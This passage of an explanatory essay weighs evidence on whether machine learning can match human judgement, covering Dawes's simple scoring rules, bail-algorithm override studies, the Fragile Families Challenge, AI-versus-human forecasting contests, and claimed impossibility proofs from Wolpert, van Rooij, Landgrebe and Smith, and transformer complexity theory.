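A better objection is that people had to decide which facts to record before any formula could use them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes agrees that experts are needed for this. He thought they were much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. The critics claim nearly the reverse, that people have a special ability to combine information.

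### Why simple rules often win

One of Dawes's rules predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex and 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite, so the rule sorted 40 of 42 couples correctly (Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). The sample is tiny, but Harford says that later small studies had similar results.

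Dawes also described a study in which graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 other students from ten facts about each. The table compares their predictions with those of several points systems. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions were unrelated to the grades.

| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
| --- | --- |
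| The average human judge | 0.33 |
| A points system fitted to a judge's own predictions | 0.50 |
| Random weights, with only their direction chosen sensibly | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to past grades, tested on new cases | 0.57 |

The most revealing result is in the second row, where a points system that imitates a judge predicts grades better than the judge does, even though all its information about grades came from the judge. The system does better because it always gives the same answer when given the same facts. A person may answer differently when tired, or after seeing a brilliant candidate who makes the next one look dull.

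If a judge's departures from their own rule are unrelated to the outcome, the correlation between their judgments and the outcome equals the rule's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the judgments' correlation with the rule. A correlation of about 0.66 between the judgments and the rule would therefore explain the whole drop from 0.50 to 0.33.

The additive score that imitates the judge also discards any interactions the judge noticed. If the judges had been using interactions skilfully, replacing them with this score should have made the predictions worse, unless the gain in consistency outweighed the loss. So the result shows only that, in this study, any skill at using interactions added little to accuracy compared with consistency. It doesn't show that people never use interactions well.

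Additive scores can also do well when facts interact. Suppose two yes-or-no facts are each worth one point alone but three points together, so each fact's effect doubles when the other holds. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive score still accounts for about 95% of the variation in the outcome. For XOR, it accounts for none. Simple rules win when facts combine more like they do in the first example, but Nadia's Friday is closer to XOR.

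### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best counterexample. In it, a formula based on facts such as a professor's age and field gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg will rightly ignore the formula.

The broken-leg case is harder to answer than most complaints about algorithms because it grants that the formula is accurate on average. The formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but that person has just broken a leg. The injury is decisive, but so rare that past records of cinema visits would contain few examples or none, and the formula has no input for it. Adding a variable for broken legs wouldn't help much, because tomorrow the obstacle might be a burst pipe or a lost wallet. Each of these is rare, though together they may be common. A person needs no statistics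 on any of them, because they understand how each could keep someone from going.

Many cases look like broken-leg cases, where an unusual fact makes the rule wrong, but aren't. Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its errors involve a real broken leg. An official who overrides the rule in those ten cases gains ten correct decisions. Suppose the official also overrides it in 40 other cases that merely seem special, and the rule was right in 32 of them. Those overrides lose 32 correct decisions and gain eight, so the total falls to 786. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overriding improves the results only if the rule was wrong in more than half of the cases chosen.

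### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Bail hearings are a good place to measure how often people choose those cases well. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The judge can also see things that aren't in any database, such as how the defendant behaves in court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases from New York City. They couldn't compare its choices directly with the judges', because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so they used differences between judges. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one 80, with cases assigned more or less at random so that both see similar people. The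 researchers can have the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The judges released everyone in both groups, so all the outcomes are known.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm could have reduced missed court appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing missed appearances. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was judges responding to "noise" as if it were signal, which fits what Dawes found with the students' grades. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise describe the same judge treating cases differently from day to day.

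This was a simulation, and a judge may reasonably care about things the algorithm wasn't predicting, such as a defendant's job or children. It also compared judges and an algorithm working separately, whereas in the broken-leg case a person sees the algorithm's advice and decides when to reject it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether judges do better than an algorithm when they override its recommendations on pretrial release. Their data came from a US city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers held the release rate fixed, so that a judge couldn't look better just by jailing more people. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

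The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. So exceptions like Meehl's broken leg do occur in court cases, and some judges recognise them. Letting every judge override the algorithm is a poor way to benefit from this skill unless the court can tell which judges have it.

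People may do better when the algorithm has plainly gone wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare screening tool show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they hadn't been told about the fault.

### Lives that nobody could predict

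Sometimes the facts don't determine the outcome, however anyone weighs them. The best-known example is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. The organisers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables covering the first nine years, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and asked them to predict the same outcomes for the other half. These included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced.

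The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. An R² of 0.05 means it is 2% to 3% smaller.

The organisers' benchmark used just four variables, three about the mother and one that was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best machine-learning entries predicted outcomes only slightly better than this benchmark. Teams also tended to make errors on the same families, whatever technique they used, which suggests that better techniques alone wouldn't have helped much.

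Ian Lundberg and colleagues, who included some of the organisers, looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 of the families. Their 2024 paper combines what they heard with a standard way of dividing up prediction error. Let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome, f(X) the true average outcome among people with those facts, and g(X) the model's prediction. Then, on average over new cases,

(Y − g(X))² = (Y − f(X))² + (f(X) − g(X))²

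The second term on the right is learning error, which a model makes if it has seen too few cases or can't represent the true pattern. More families or a better method would reduce it. The first term is irreducible error, which comes from people with identical records having different outcomes. More families with the same variables can't reduce it. It includes the effects of things that were not measured, were measured badly, or hadn't happened yet when the prediction was made.

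"Irreducible" error therefore means error that can't be reduced using these facts. A survey that recorded something new and relevant about the child's life at age nine would move some of the error out of the first term, but it couldn't record an accident that happened when the child was twelve.

The equation doesn't give the size of each part in the Challenge. The learning error could have been large, because there were only about 2,100 families to learn from and far more variables than families. The Challenge's results therefore don't rule out much better predictions from a larger study. But they are poor evidence for human insight, because no person made better predictions from the same data.

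A complexity researcher writing in Stuff describes working on a much larger Mexican study, which used the records of more than half a million university students to predict who would finish their degrees on time. The best algorithms, including one designed for the task, were right about 80% of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, background and other recorded features, yet some finished on time and others didn't. If 80 of 100 students with identical records finish on time, the best possible prediction is that all 100 will, and 20 of those predictions will be wrong.

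The researcher presents such errors as a limit on AI that may make human supervision permanently necessary in health care. But the errors come from overlap in the records, so a human adviser who had only those records would be wrong at least as often. The minimum error rate is lower for people than for machines only if people have other information, such as from a conversation with the student.

### Forecasting world events

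The bail algorithm and the Challenge entries worked from fixed lists of variables, so neither could have used a sentence about a broken leg, as a language model can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Forecasting world events also calls for the kind of judgement that critics have in mind, and the forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

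On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a platform where people assign probabilities to future events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude and whether American states or EU countries would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing.

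The Cup is open to anyone, so it doesn't necessarily attract the best human forecasters. It also rewards entrants for staying closer to the truth than others for longer, which favours a program that can tirelessly update hundreds of forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* shows how much participation affects the rankings. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

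ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

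Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and done little updating, unlike in their normal practice. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It also pointed out that GPT-4.5's earlier forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices GPT-4.5 was shown. A system can score well by copying the price, which already contains other forecasters' judgement. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that as of 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price it was given.

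Metaculus has run a fairer contest between bots and ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros. Both answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. For its main comparison, Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten leading bots into another. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The bots would score −20, for example, if they gave the actual outcome 61% and the Pros gave it 75%.

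| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. On the same scale, it would mean the bots giving 74.8% where the Pros gave 75%. Good Judgment's remark in July that the Pros had won all of these contests "by a large margin" is therefore out of date. But the samples are too small to show that the bots are equal to the Pros. For the 99 shared questions in spring, the plausible range for the average was −4.87 to 2.37.

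Individual Pros still look stronger than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, according to Metaculus, but the ranking used total points, which penalised bots that skipped questions. One bot answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished below all ten Pros, although its average score per question was higher than six of theirs. By summer, Wilson reports, only four Pros finished above every bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots in spring, when the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team. This was probably because different forecasters' mistakes partly cancel out, which is also why consistency helped Dawes's formulas. Adding weak bots didn't help, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

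If people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, machines could match them and then stop improving. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. Sport may be a misleading guide, because leagues work hard to keep results uncertain. Despite these small margins, the post estimates a roughly 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people.

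### Where people still lead

In forecasting, people last clearly outperformed AI under equal conditions in the second quarter of 2025. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that people may still be ahead on questions about events years away, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Conditional questions are another possible exception. To estimate how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election, for example, a forecaster has to work out how one event changes the chances of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In late 2026, experts at the institute believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional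 questions, and the institute is preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

The bail study did find that a tenth of the judges outperformed the algorithm in the same court when they overrode it. Those judges may have had facts that the algorithm lacked, however, and the algorithm was a simple risk tool rather than a current language model.

People lead AI by the widest margin on finished work. The best agent matched or beat the freelancers on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects, but those projects mostly test craft rather than the weighing of circumstances. Results are less clear on tests closer to the critics' claim. Leading models now score above the median human recruit on Epoch AI's board game, and CL-bench Life has no human scores for comparison.

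## Is there a proof that machine learning can never do this?

Several researchers claim to have proved that machine learning will never match people at weighing circumstances. A proof could establish this, but low scores can't, since the next model may do better. The researchers' arguments start from theorems or from premises about nature, none of which is enough on its own to prove that machine learning will never succeed.

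### No free lunch

David Wolpert published the best-known theorem, called "no free lunch", in 1996. A small case is easy to check by hand. Suppose three yes-or-no facts determine whether a meeting can move to Friday, so there are eight possible combinations. An assistant has seen the right answer for five of them and must guess the other three. Those three answers can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Whatever the assistant guesses, one pattern agrees with all three guesses, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. If all eight patterns are equally likely, the assistant will get half its guesses right on average (12 out of 24 across the eight patterns).

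The calculation doesn't depend on how the assistant learned. A huge neural network and a coin flip both average 50%. With k possible answers instead of two, every learner's expected error is (k − 1)/k, according to the version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). Trying several methods and keeping the one with the best record doesn't help either, because a scientist who chooses among learning algorithms is in effect another learning algorithm, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out.

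But an experienced secretary who had seen only the same five cases would also average 50%, because the result applies to people as well as machines. This average comes from assuming that all patterns are equally likely, which makes past cases useless as evidence about new ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under this assumption is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

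Without that assumption, a learner's expected accuracy depends on how well its guesses suit the world. It is the average of the learner's scores on all the possible patterns, weighted by each pattern's probability. If the pattern that the assistant guesses has a probability of one half, and the other seven share the rest equally, the assistant's expected accuracy is 71%. If the exact opposite pattern has a probability of one half instead, the figure is 29%.

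*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that learning can be general only relative to some range of tasks. That seems right, but the same is true of human learning. To prove that machine learning can never handle real-world context, a critic would have to show that real situations follow patterns that suit human learners but that no machine's built-in assumptions could fit. The theorem has no bearing on this, and AlphaFold 2's success with unfamiliar proteins shows that a machine's assumptions sometimes fit very well.

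### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from data?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to what critics want. It offers a proof that learning to behave like a human from examples is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast to be feasible as situations get more complex. If a method needs n³ steps for a situation that takes n bits to describe, going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies the work by eight. If it needs 2ⁿ steps, the same change multiplies the work by about a quadrillion.

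The proof assumes, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a kind of computation. If so, a suitable algorithm exists, and the question is whether anyone could find it through machine learning in a realistic amount of time. So even if the proof worked, it wouldn't support the claim that no algorithm can handle context.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The resulting program has to fit in a given amount of memory. It only needs to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, which would be 2% if two out of 100 possible responses were human-like. The method only needs to produce such a program some of the time. The margin over chance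 may shrink as the length of the situation, n, increases, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

Van Rooij and colleagues then bring in a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program below a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to work out which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable, given a standard assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

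1. Suppose there is a fast method for Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method can't exist.

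*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to the second step, arguing that a method can learn human behaviour without being able to learn from arbitrary strings of bits. In the formal proof, the examples may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess.

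Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, yet neural networks learned to classify those pictures years ago. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

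Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be even harder than Ingenia's, because real data are messy and incomplete. Ingenia's problem is easier in that respect, but requiring a method that works for any source of examples may make it harder, so the result doesn't establish a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out very complicated algorithms, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy replies that people often need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become easier if the data include what they wrote down. Leaving it out can make the task unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, which a human colleague couldn't do either.

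The objection to the second step invalidates the proof as it stands but leaves the original question open. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn. A correct proof either way would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

Some evidence also counts against the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's systems fail to meet even Ingenia's very low standard. Yet GPT-5.4 met at least about 60% of the criteria on 77% of the tasks in *CL-bench Life*, which is hard to describe as barely better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues call such systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. Careful tests do uncover serious errors, but this reply makes it hard to say what result would count against the theory. Their practical conclusion also covers only "the next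 few decades or so", not all time.

### Can anyone model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that machine learning can never do this. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run inside a computer. A complex system, in their sense, evolves, has parts that depend on one another and on their surroundings, and has no fixed set of possible states.

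The formal core of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. If players start with £100, the typical player has 52p after 100 rounds, while the average is about £13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts.

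Landgrebe and Smith point out that a model's performance on past data predicts its future performance only if the past and future data come from the same distribution. They argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so training data can never adequately represent what comes next, and good test results don't guarantee that a model will perform well in the future.

The gamble shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make competent action impossible. Suppose the player stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round and keeps the rest. A win then multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so one of each leaves them slightly richer. After 100 rounds, the typical player has turned £100 into about £186 without predicting a single result. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, so this doesn't refute them. But if competent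 action is impossible in those systems, some further feature must make it so.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that machine learning can never do this either. Like the Ben-David bound, it means only that a model could fail in new conditions. FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms in an ocean where its training data contained none, because the same physics applied there.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) makes a similar complaint about the word "cannot", which might mean that no currently known mathematics can model a complex system, or that no mathematics ever could. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the second in their book but give evidence only for the first. They claim the kind of impossibility that Turing proved for the halting problem (no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop), but offer no comparable proof.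 They cite eminent physicists who ruled out the needed revolution in mathematics, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority.

His other objection, which matters more for practical work, is that a machine doesn't need a perfect model. Human drivers don't have one, and a self-driving car only has to be as safe as they are. People act on incomplete models all the time, and Rapaport suggests that they have to, since anyone who tried to take everything into account would be overwhelmed.

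Landgrebe and Smith give a possible answer in a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes. They write that even an approximate model will fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a problem for long-range prediction. An error that starts at 1% and doubles every day passes 100% within a week. But someone who checks the facts every morning and starts again with a 1% error never has to act on one larger than 2%. An office assistant can reread the inbox before each decision, so it rarely needs to predict a whole week from Monday's information.

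In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine's partial emulation of a mind to a weather forecast. The comparison helps their critics, because the atmosphere is a textbook complex system and people plan flights and evacuations around imperfect forecasts of it. A partial emulation could be anything from useless to better than the best human expert, so the argument needs to show how good one can get.

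Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger reply to people who appeal to physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. They answer that nobody has the equations or can measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles involved. That is a good answer, because being able to simulate a brain in principle doesn't tell anyone how to build the simulation. They add that even an exact copy of one brain couldn't forecast an open environment, but the original person can't either and still manages to live in one.

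Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people respond adequately to processes that nobody can model, and this ability is what they mean by intelligence. So competent action doesn't require a mathematical model of the surroundings. Their argument must instead depend on their other premise, that a machine can respond this way only by emulating the human neurocognitive system. That premise is also open to doubt. As Rapaport notes, many AI researchers only want a program that gets similar results, by whatever means.

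Dialogue is a good test of this argument. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier statement of the case by Landgrebe and Smith, starts from the premise that the type of behaviour found in human dialogues cannot be modelled mathematically. Since then, language models, which are mathematical models, have become able to hold long conversations. Landgrebe and Smith reply in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that these models don't understand their prompts and "do not know anything". That may be true, but the 2019 premise was about behaviour. If their objection is now about understanding, it no longer shows that a machine must give Nadia the wrong advice.

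Philosophers have taken the book seriously. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, calls it "formidable". Hastings (2024), in *In Our Own Image*, introduces a collection of responses to the book. In that collection, Simon questions whether human intelligence differs in kind from computation, Hastings and a co-author ask whether the book's argument covers artificial systems that develop in contact with the world instead of being fully engineered, and Martinelli broadly agrees with the book and adds his own argument. Landgrebe and Smith kept to their main thesis in their reply to the collection.

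Landgrebe and Smith have since examined the evidence from benchmarks. They conclude that high scores are weaker evidence of general ability than they seem, because training data that contain the test questions can inflate scores and some coding tests have rejected correct answers. But they accept that faulty tests don't show that the ability is absent. They also predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because machines can't cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training data. Taken literally, that claim about sequences is already wrong, since nearly every long prompt is a new sequence. If it means new kinds of problem, it repeats the sceptics' claim about interpolation, which only experiments can settle.

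### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

Some limits on current AI have been proved, but the proofs apply to particular designs. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can, in a single pass, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any practical system uses.

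TC⁰ includes parity, the many-fact version of the school run, so the limit doesn't stop a transformer from handling facts that interact. The limit matters when each step depends on the result of the one before. An example is following a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups on a table. Finding where the third cup ends up seems to require working through the list in some order. Most theorists believe, though no one has proved, that no fixed number of parallel steps is enough for lists of every length. If they are right, there will always be a list too long for a given transformer to follow in one pass. A group chat in which people keep changing a plan has a little of the same structure, though usually with far fewer steps.

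Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou gave a simpler example in 2024, for a single layer. Suppose the input contains one list of each employee's office and a second list of each office's manager, and the question is who manages Ana's office. The layer can look up Ana's office, but it can't use that result to choose an entry from the second list, because the result isn't available until the layer has finished. It would have to pass on the whole second list, since any entry might be the one needed. With 10,000 offices and 10,000 possible managers, that is about 133,000 bits, and a layer can pass on only a fixed amount. A second layer avoids the problem, since it can use the office that the first one found.

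Merrill and Sabharwal think similar limits probably apply to other designs. Developers can train huge models because the calculations run in parallel, but a network that does nearly everything in parallel can do few steps that must follow one another. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

This limit applies to a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new arrangement after each instruction. Each step is then easy because it requires only the last arrangement and the next instruction. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that, with enough intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can carry out computations believed to be beyond it in one pass. The number of steps has to grow with the problem, so the model is then limited by time and memory.

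Tools help further. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2025 study by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles got large enough. Moving a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Critics pointed out that the models didn't have room to write out the largest solutions, although this doesn't explain failures on smaller ones. A program of a few lines can list the moves for any number of discs, and a model with access to a computer only has to write that program.

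Keeping intermediate work seems to matter in practice too, since GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

None of this means that training will teach a model to use its extra steps well. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey by Peiyang Song, Pengrui Han and Noah Goodman, separates failures that appear only in particular applications, or after small changes in wording, from "fundamental" ones that it describes as intrinsic to the architecture. A survey of observed failures can't prove that even the fundamental ones are permanent. In one well-known failure, the reversal curse, a model that has learned from its training data that A is B can't answer when asked what B is. Training on facts written in both directions reduces the problem, and models usually manage the reversal when the fact is in their supplied context. Even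 if a failure did come from the transformer design, it would not apply to learned systems with other designs.

### LeCun's case for a different kind of learning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, is pessimistic about language models but optimistic about machine learning. He thinks language models won't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little of what people learn by seeing the world and acting in it. He proposes a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, and uses those predictions to plan. It would predict an abstract description of the scene rather than every pixel, so it could leave out details such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree.

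LeCun supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, that makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. This suggests that text isn't the only plentiful source of data, but bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns. Children born blind receive far less sensory data and still learn to judge complicated situations.

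He also argues that errors build up. If each token has a probability e of making an answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. The formula is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are irreversible. If the model notices and repairs 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise ruin the answer, its chance of being right over 10,000 tokens rises to about 90%. How often models recover is an empirical question, and the rate has changed a great deal as developers have trained them to check their own reasoning.

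There is some evidence that LeCun's approach works. In 2025, Meta researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for robot arms, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, in laboratories it had never seen. That is a good result from little robot data, but it is far from working out who is coming to a book club dinner, and it doesn't show that language models couldn't learn to do that first.

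The evidence on language models is mixed. They do badly on workout logs and other raw records of behaviour, which is roughly what LeCun would expect. But GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, which should be difficult for a system that had learned only how people write. Some philosophers think the question is already settled in the models' favour. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) links to an article in which Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues answer yes.

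It is also getting harder to say what LeCun's prediction covers. Leading models now train on images as well as text, and they learn partly from the results of their own actions. If one of them reached human-level intelligence, he could reasonably say that it had become more like the system he wanted. He also proposes a neural network that learns from data, so even if he is right about language models, that would lend very little support to critics of machine learning in general.

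## What results would show whether the gap is closing?

No known theorem shows that machine learning must fail at weighing connected facts, so the evidence has to come from experiments. But a low score has at least four possible explanations. What any system can learn from examples or rewards may be permanently limited, the system may have a gap that better training and tools are closing, the input may lack the deciding facts, or the outcome may depend on something nobody could have predicted, like the burst pipe that closed Leo's school.

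Different failures can have different causes, so more than one of these explanations may be true. They predict different results when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Explanation | If someone lists the relevant facts neatly | If the model practises first | People with the same material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent limit | Models still fail on new combinations | Helps only with the combinations practised | Succeed |
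| Closing gap | Helps, but less with each generation | Helps with new combinations too | Do better for now |
| Missing facts | Helps only if the list adds the missing fact | Helps only if practice reveals the fact | Fail too, or ask |
| Unpredictable events | No help | No help | Fail about as often |

### Moving a meeting in an invented office

One way to separate the explanations is to write 400 scheduling problems, each in several versions. In the neat version, the model gets a short list of the relevant facts. In the scattered version, the same facts are spread across 200 files.

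Half the problems combine familiar facts, such as a time difference and a school run. The other half need combinations that are very unlikely to appear in the model's training data, so the experimenter has to invent some rules, as CL-bench does. For example, a client called the Guild might count its hours from sunrise, and the office's only meeting room might flood at high tide. To book a call for the Guild's fourth hour, the assistant has to convert the time and then check the tide.

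Some participants start immediately, while others first solve 20 problems from the same office and see the right answers. The practice problems cover every rule but leave out the combinations of rules used in the test. Competent people also do both versions, with the same files and reasonable time.

A model might solve 90% of familiar problems and 86% of new ones when the facts are in a neat list, but only 50% and 47% when they are scattered across files. Nearly all its difficulty would then be in finding the facts, and a better search tool might fix it. Suppose instead that it solved 90% of familiar problems and 45% of new ones from the list, and 86% and 42% from the scattered files. That would look much more like the failure critics describe, in which the model finds the facts but can't combine them in unfamiliar ways. If practice then raised people's scores on the new problems from 60%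 to 85% but left the model's at 45%, that would be a serious problem for machine learning.

Testing the other two explanations requires extra problems. In some, the experimenter removes a fact needed to make the decision, so the right response is to ask for it. In others, a random event spoils one in five plans after the decision is made. Nobody can get more than 80% of those outcomes right in the long run, so a model that scores 78% can barely improve.

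Existing tests cover parts of this design. The programmer Simon Willison reports that on OpenAI's eight-needle test, which hides eight items in a long text, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on longer ones of up to a million. So Astra probably doesn't fail at office work just because it can't find things in long inputs. But Nadia's assistant has to look for Leo without being told to, and a needle test doesn't measure that because its prompt specifies what to find. *ClawForge* (2026) generates command-line tasks that start from conflicting records, which would help an experimenter produce new scattered problems. Epoch AI already uses EBR-bench to compare play with and without practice.

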